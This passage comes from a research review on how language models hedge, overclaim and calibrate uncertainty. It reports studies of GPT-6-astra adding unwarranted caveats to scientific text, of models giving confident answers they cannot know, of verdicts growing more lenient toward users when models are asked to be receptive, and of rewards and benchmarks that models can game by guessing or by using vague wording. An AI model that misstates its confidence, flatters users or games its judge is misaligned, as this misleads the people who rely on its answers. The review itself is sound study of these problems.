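In result paragraphs, GPT-6-astra's rate was more than 30 times the authors'. The authors' rate was only about one sentence in 20 paragraphs, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is very large. In one discussion paragraph, the authors wrote that their results "imply that ACML is a general model", whereas GPT-6-astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

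The newer GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap. When Claude used extended thinking in a later experiment with a very similar prompt, its rate across all paragraph types was 0.11, compared with 0.72 for GPT-6-astra.

In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet of facts about a paper's method and results. The sheet left out the authors' interpretations, so the models had no overstated claims to correct. GPT-6-astra still produced 0.52 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in result paragraphs and 0.98 in discussions, the highest rates of any model. Correcting overstated claims therefore can't be the only reason for these qualifications.

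### Nine ways of asking

Liao and colleagues then used nine prompts, P1 to P9, to vary the request while keeping the paragraphs the same. This is close to the ideal test of whether models hedge to avoid criticism. The last column has no figures for P8 and P9 because the study doesn't report them.

| Prompt | Request | Softened by GPT-6-astra | Retracted by GPT-6-astra | Softened by Claude Opus 5.5 |
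| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% | 3% |
| P2 | Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% |
| P3 | Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% | 7% |
| P4 | Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% |
| P5 | Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% |
| P6 | Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% |
| P7 | Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% | 14% |
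| P8 | Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – |
| P9 | State claims as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – |

When asked to polish a text, no model added ungrounded qualifications, even for a conference paper. The models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some under that prompt. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect, although a critical reviewer matters to an author mainly because the paper might be rejected. The models therefore responded more to the prospect of criticism than to the risk of rejection, which fits well with the idea that hedges shield a writer from criticism.

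When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6-astra still added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, about 80% of its rate when asked to withstand peer review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added about as many as they did for peer review. Asking for claims as strong as the evidence warrants cut GPT-6-astra's rate to 0.39, still far more than polishing produced. Any request to check the claims seems to trigger much of the caution, whether or not it mentions a critic, which counts against the idea that models hedge only to avoid criticism.

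This doesn't rule out that models hedge to avoid criticism, however. The accuracy prompts also said that the paper was going to a top conference, and a model could easily infer that reviewers would read it. Asking a model to polish a paper for the same conference added no hedging, but a request to polish gives a model little reason to change any claims. A request to make an internal report accurate would separate the effect of asking for accuracy from the effect of expecting review, but none of the nine prompts does this.

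The researchers also had models criticise a paragraph as a reviewer would and then revise it to address the criticism. After one round, GPT-5.5 retracted 10.8% of the original claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%, although it added qualifications. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

More caution was almost inevitable here, because the prompt required the models to address the criticism without running new experiments. If a reviewer objects that a claim is unproven, the main options left are to qualify it or drop it. The difference between the GPT models and Claude is more informative, since they worked under the same restrictions.

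### Was the caution justified?

A qualification that has no support in its own paragraph may still be accurate given the whole paper. Two PhD students therefore compared the rewrites GPT-6-astra wrote to address a reviewer's likely concerns with the full papers. They examined 58 claims, including all 46 that the labelling model had marked as retracted.

Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper were warranted, and all four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary.

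The two students agreed on only 18 retractions, while the labelling model found 46, so the retraction rates in the tables above are probably too high. Both students called 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary. None involved a claim that both considered supported. The retractions look much more like corrections than attempts to avoid criticism.

The added qualifications did worse. The students checked 60, with 36 from GPT-6-astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, and they disagreed about the other 5. A redundant qualification was true but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

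A model that hedges to avoid criticism would add redundant qualifications, because they can protect a paper from a careless reviewer without informing a careful one. But a model that checks claims too zealously would add them too. "Ungrounded" qualifications also aren't necessarily false. Of those the students checked, 16 were warranted, more than a quarter, even though the model couldn't see the rest of the paper.

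### How reviewers and readers respond

Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored paragraphs from 1 to 10 and gave the defensive versions higher scores. GPT-6-astra's rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's scored 0.69 points higher.

Those rewrites differed in other ways too, so Liao and colleagues had Grok delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of them. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of the drop may come from lost content, since it was larger when Grok deleted more words. The reviewers also saw each paragraph alone, and a qualification that is redundant in a full paper may be useful to someone who can't see the limitations section.

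Human readers were less impressed. Four PhD students rated polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, and none of them saw both versions of the same paragraph.

| Rating | Polished | Defensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The four readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra hedging didn't stop them from understanding the text. But four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and the versions they compared were whole rewrites that differed in more than their hedging.

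### Why added hedges lowered other review scores

Another study from the same month, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite preference among AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, each in a confident version and a hedged one, with instructions to keep the content and the scope of the claims the same. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6.

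All six AI reviewers scored the confident version of a paper above the hedged version more often than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. All six also scored the heavily hedged versions below the originals on average. Removing the few hedges in the originals didn't reliably help, since it raised scores significantly with only two reviewers and lowered them significantly with two others.

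The researchers also used a program to insert hedges into the confident versions and boosters into the hedged ones. The table shows the share of papers whose score fell or rose after each change.

| AI reviewer | Hedges added: fell / rose | Boosters added: fell / rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% / 7% | 21% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% / 6% | 23% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% / 26% | 37% / 22% |

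Adding boosters hurt about as much as adding hedges with two of the three reviewers, even though the program inserted only about a third as many boosters. Macharla Vasu and colleagues read the results for hedges as a consistent penalty for hedging, but some of that penalty may come from awkward sentences, because a program that inserts words into finished prose can easily produce a phrase like "clearly may". The comparison of full rewrites is better evidence because a language model wrote both versions as continuous text.

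The difference between hedge words and stated limitations could explain why the two studies disagree. Consider three invented versions of a claim:

- **Plain:** "The method improves translation."
- **With a hedge word:** "The method may improve translation."
- **With a limitation:** "The method improves translation between the two languages tested."

"May" makes the claim less certain without narrowing it, and it understates the result if the experiments do show an improvement. The limitation narrows the claim but leaves it just as certain, so a reviewer who checks whether claims match the evidence has good reason to reward the limitation and mark down the "may".

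The review scores fit this explanation. Deleting qualifications lowered soundness scores more than overall scores, and the AI reviewers had been told to judge soundness by whether the claims matched the evidence. Their criticisms of overclaiming averaged 0.31 per review for GPT-6-astra's defensive rewrites, compared with 0.73 for its polished ones. They complained more often that the defensive rewrites were too cautious, but still gave them higher scores. In *Style over Substance?*, where the scope of the claims was supposed to stay fixed, all six reviewers gave the hedged papers lower marks for soundness.

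This is probably a large part of the answer, but neither study tested it directly. The studies used different reviewer models, and one had them judge single paragraphs while the other used whole papers. The hedged papers also had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so the amount may matter as much as the type. A direct test would give the same reviewers plain, hedged and limited versions of the same papers.

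### Politeness as a cause of overconfidence

Some writers expect social pressure to make models hedge too little. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that people who rate model answers reward helpful, fluent replies and penalise admissions of doubt. A model trained on those ratings learns to sound sure, because a confident answer seems more cooperative than "I don't know". In one of the paper's examples, a model without a clock gives an exact time for Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it couldn't have known.

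The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from "bullshit". A liar needs to know or believe something about the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and wants only to make an impression. DeVilling applies this to training and concludes that models are structurally indifferent to truth. The account doesn't require a model to intend to deceive.

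*The Polite Liar* gives examples and cites earlier studies, but it doesn't measure hedging. Its prediction fits the short factual answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, in which models hedged only about a quarter of their mistakes. But GPT-6-astra contradicts the prediction by adding doubts that aren't in its source.

The broader idea that wording depends on the impression it makes could explain both too much and too little hedging. Someone who asks for the time wants an answer, and an author worried about reviewers may welcome caution. But because the idea can explain both outcomes, it is hard to test unless it specifies in advance which audiences reward more hedging and which reward less.

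### Hedging as a conversational good

Hedging for social reasons isn't necessarily a fault. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with another person's view while remaining free to disagree. Hedging is one of its features, along with acknowledging the other view and emphasising points of agreement. "I can see why you were angry, but I think you were wrong to read her messages" expresses the same judgment as "You were wrong" but is more receptive.

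The researchers had language models rewrite replies that told people on Reddit they had behaved badly, making the replies more receptive without changing the verdict. In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants compared the two versions. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites, so the preference didn't come only from sympathy.

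For replies that models had originally written, the gain was just 0.13 points. Those replies were already much more receptive than the human ones, so there was less to improve. The rewrites also changed several features at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from hedging. Participants predicted what other people would do, which may differ from how someone reacts to criticism of their own behaviour.

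Tactful wording becomes a problem if it changes the verdict. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict from the user's point of view and again in a neutral third-person version. Their score works out as:

$$\text{deference} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - h}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the share of cases in which the model blames the user less when the user tells the story, and $h$ is the share in which it blames the user more. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

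That seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that blame was missing. The models here were newer and the prompts were different, and either could explain the discrepancy. An average near 0.5 can also result from individual changes that cancel out, though it rules out a strong tendency to side with the user.

Asking the models to be more receptive made their verdicts easier on the user. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Claude had been harsher on the user more often than easier, by 6 percentage points, and became easier more often than harsher, by 12 points. When the models answered first and then reworded the answer to be more receptive, their scores barely moved, reaching 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. Both still became much more receptive, so a model can soften its wording without becoming more lenient.

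## What does training reward, and can it make hedging accurate?

Training can push models towards too little hedging or too much, depending on what it rewards. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and tests that count only right answers reward guessing. Rewards that penalize false claims can make models hedge too much. Extra training and better prompts can make hedges more accurate, but most of the evidence comes from short answers to factual questions. It also doesn't show whether the models still hedge about as often as people do.

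### Raters and reward models

RLHF usually uses a reward model, a separate program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If hedged answers get lower scores, the language model learns to hedge less, even when it is unsure.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in models that are now very old. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 tended to use more hedges than boosters before RLHF, and more boosters than hedges after it. An open reward model scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for answers with boosters and −1.86 for hedged ones. That fits the answers Sadi and colleagues collected, which contained few boosters as well as few hedges.

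The evidence that human raters penalize hedging is weaker. In the preference data behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty. But hedged answers are also wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for their mistakes.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by giving five reward models the same answer in direct and hedged forms, such as "The answer is 1885" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1885". When an answer is wrong, a good reward model should score the hedged version higher, but all five scored the direct one higher. Hedging a right answer also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6% when they had to choose between it and a wrong one. One of the five is the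 reward model from the 2024 study and the other four are newer, so the bias isn't limited to one older model.

The bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. Like Ji and colleagues, Fein and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that separates hedged wording from direct wording. They then removed it before the reward model calculated its score:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

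Here $h$ stands for the activations, $p$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that direction to remove. After the change, the reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and to hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

A related correction, for answers that end with a stated confidence level, had to be applied more carefully, because removing the full direction doubled one reward model's calibration score but cut another's by more than half. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it isn't clear how much its hedging would improve.

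### Tests that reward guessing

Tests of a model's knowledge create a different incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". Wrong answers carry no penalty either, so always guessing gives a model the best chance of a high score.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so it scores higher than saying "I don't know."

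The paper proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. The expected score of an answer with confidence $p$ is then:

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$. "I don't know" still scores 0, so the model does best by answering when $p$ is above $t$ and declining when it is below.

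| Threshold | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 |

(The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The argument is convincing for refusals but applies less neatly to hedges. A test that checks only the year can give full marks to "It was probably 1883", so it doesn't necessarily penalize the hedge, but it doesn't reward it either. Adding a penalty for wrong answers doesn't fix this, because the model's only useful choices are still to answer or decline. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 99% sure would both answer, and neither would score higher by expressing its confidence. Rewarding accurate hedges would require a score that also depends on the confidence expressed.

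Pretraining doesn't have the same problem. If a model's probabilities for plausible statements were consistently too high, lowering them would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have corrected them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result concerns probabilities rather than hedges, but it suggests that later training can make a model's existing estimates of uncertainty less accurate.

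### Rewards that encourage hedging

A reward that punishes false claims makes vague ones attractive. "A dog, or possibly a fox, is lying on what may be a sofa" is harder to mark wrong than "A dog is lying on a sofa". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, includes a safeguard against captions that try to fool the judge this way. A program counts hedges and either-or phrases, and each one above a free allowance lowers the reward:

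$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $n$ is the number of matches, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the allowance, which grows with the length of the caption. With an allowance of two, a caption with seven hedges would keep about 61% of its reward.

AI reviewers can create a similar incentive. Those in the study by Liao and colleagues gave higher scores to paragraphs with ungrounded qualifications, so a model trained on such scores could easily learn to add caveats the way GPT-6-astra does. This is only a possible explanation for GPT-6-astra's caveats, because Liao and colleagues tested finished models, not how they were trained.

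### How readers respond

Readers pay attention to hedges, so badly placed ones mislead them. Zhou and colleagues showed people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants relied on the answer almost 90% of the time when it began with a booster, and almost as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

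Other participants played 50 rounds, saw the full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right choice 97% of the time. The researchers also gave some players five confident wrong answers early on, and gave others five hedged right answers. Once the AI was again hedging only its wrong answers, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. Each group had only 25 people, but the gap suggests that confident wrong answers harm people's later choices more than hedged right answers do.

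The same hedge can also have less effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to express confidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers expressed weak certainty, compared with about 4% in English. The researchers then tested bilingual readers in all the languages except Mandarin, showing each reader answers in English and one other language.

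People who read both Japanese and English relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese. Because the same people read both versions, the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general. A likely reason is that hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers take them less seriously. If so, users of a model that hedged everything would learn to ignore its hedges.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer that contained a booster. For GPT-4o, the figure was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures cover only answers with boosters and don't account for how common boosters are in each language, so they don't show that Japanese readers face more risk overall.

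Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when hedges appear in the right or wrong places. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it out of the person's sight. They asked 210 people to read parts of these recordings and decide whether to accept each move. One group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely, and two other groups saw the same descriptions with hedges added to some.

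For one of those groups, the researchers hedged only the moves they knew were wrong. For the other, they hedged moves where GPT-4.1 had spread its stated belief over many pieces, a sign of uncertainty. The table shows how often people accepted the moves.

| Move | Description only | Group with hedges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, with a hedge from the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, with a hedge based on the model's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
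| Right, with a hedge based on the model's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but missed by the model's uncertainty signal | 56% | 62% |

The drop from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, and people accepted right moves nearly as often as before. The drop from 87% to 49% is larger but less certain, because it covers only 13 moves and Poelitz and colleagues didn't test it separately. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by about 18 percentage points with the model-based hedges, but that drop could be due to chance.

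GPT-4.1's hedges were almost no help to begin with in identifying which moves to reject. Of the 42 moves it marked with a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might give a better signal. Still, making a model express more doubt won't help its users much if the answers it hedges are barely more likely to be wrong than the rest.

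### Hedges that match internal confidence

One way to place hedges better is to fine-tune a model on hedged versions of its own answers. This is the idea behind Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate how many of the other answers don't contradict it.
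3. Choose a matching phrase from a scale of nine, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. Have another language model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the results.

Suppose a model gives 1883 as the opening year of the Brooklyn Bridge seven times and 1885 three times. Each 1883 answer agrees with six of the other nine, so it is rewritten as "It is likely that the bridge opened in 1883". Each 1885 answer agrees with two of the other nine and becomes "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1885". All ten go into the training data without anyone having to mark them right or wrong, so the model learns to hedge without learning to prefer a different year.

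The researchers trained three models on questions from PopQA and scored them with cMFG, the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The gains carried over to new questions. Without more training, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, compared with about 0.60 when it was prompted to hedge. Its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with an ordinary prompt. These results don't show that the method would work for essays or conversation.

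Always writing "maybe" would score 0.75, so these scores are less impressive than they look. But the tuned 13B model used all nine phrases, and choosing a level of certainty at random would score only about 0.67. The model's 0.78 is therefore decent evidence that it had learned something about its own confidence, while Tülu's 0.71 is much weaker evidence.

*MetaFaith* tries to improve faithfulness without training. It uses a master prompt to have a language model write instructions for hedging, based on how people reflect on their own thinking. The instructions tell the answering model to consider how sure it is and say so in its answer. They go into that model's system prompt, so the method also works on commercial models whose inner workings are private.

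Faithfulness improved by up to 61% in tests on 14 models and ten datasets. A 61% rise would take a model from 0.36 to 0.58, or from 0.50 to 0.80, depending on its starting score. Human judges chose the method's answers over those from a simple request for hedges 83% of the time. A single prompt worked on all the datasets, which included mathematics, science and trivia, so there is better evidence that this method works across subjects than there is for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

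Neither method corrects a model that is consistently wrong, because its repeated answers show no uncertainty.

### Hedges that match correctness

Matching hedges to the facts requires some answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses them to correct a model's confidence before rewriting its answer. In the most successful version, the method works like this:

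1. Ask the question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence.
2. Adjust that confidence with a formula fitted to marked answers.
3. Search a list of hedges for the ones that readers would take to mean roughly the adjusted confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

The adjustment is:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

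Here $\mu$ is the original confidence and $\mu'$ is the adjusted one. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, $\sigma$ turns them back, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the marked answers. If $w$ were 1 and $b$ were −1.5, a confidence of 90% would become about 67%, so the rewritten answer might say "probably" instead of "almost certainly".

The researchers tested five open models on three question sets. Rewriting the answers cut calibration error by 45% to 59% when the formula came from the same question set, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. The method also did better than a prompt that asked for hedges and a version that let the rewriting model choose the hedge.

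The paper also reports better "faithfulness", but it uses the word differently from Yona and colleagues. It measures faithfulness by how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, so the score depends on whether the answer was correct, not on the model's internal confidence.

Human readers might see less improvement than these results show, because three small language models stood in for them and scored both the hedges in the list and the rewritten answers. A method that picks hedges by these models' scores should do well when the same models grade it. The adjustment keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as $w$ is positive. It can therefore make "probably" mean the right percentage, but it can't fix a signal that is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which was the problem in the puzzle study.

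Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a model to hedge according to its own uncertainty and then tested whether its hedges matched the facts. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty. They had larger models such as GPT-5 write sentences at each level and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of them.

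| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| After fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On held-out SimpleQA questions, fine-tuning helped less than asking for hedges, but on NQ-Open, which wasn't used in training, it helped far more. This is surprising because fine-tuning usually works best on questions like those in the training data. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned only one small model, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The AUROC also counts a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from better refusals rather than better hedges.

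The published prompt for the training sentences also supplied the correct answer, so if Qwen consistently gave a wrong answer, it could have learned from a confident sentence with the right one. This probably taught Qwen few useful facts, since there were only 200 questions, but it means the sentences didn't always express doubt about the answer Qwen would have given.

Simply asking for hedges also works better with some models than with others. On SimpleQA, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. A method that outperforms asking on one model may therefore be no better than asking on another.

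Making hedges match a model's correctness can also conflict with making them match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* found that leading methods for matching confidence to correctness mostly failed to make hedges reflect internal confidence more closely, and sometimes made them reflect it less.

### Accurate hedging and normal hedging

None of the published results for these four methods compares the amount of hedging with that in human writing of the same kind. The human raters for *MetaFaith* compared its answers only with answers from another prompt. A method could therefore score well on accuracy and still hedge much more or less than people do.

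In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, 54% of the tuned 13B model's answers on PopQA used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film Two of Us, the model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A person with so little confidence in the answer would say "I don't know" or "Maybe Bryan Elsley?" The faithfulness measure doesn't penalise the odd wording, because "unlikely" correctly expresses low confidence.

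The amount of hedging is also a problem. "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else" has one hedge in 13 words, or 77 per 1,000. That is five times the average in the research articles Hyland studied, though very short answers exaggerate the rate. The rate should be compared with that of people answering the same questions from memory.

The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* limits how often a model hedges, regardless of whether the hedges are justified. A "possibly" about a blurred object counts as much toward the limit as one about an object in plain view.

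In some kinds of writing, a model can't hedge in a way that both matches its confidence and suits the genre. Suppose a model writes an encyclopedia entry about an obscure politician and is unsure of half the dates. Hedging each of those dates would report its confidence accurately, but the entry wouldn't read like an encyclopedia. A human author would look the dates up or leave them out.
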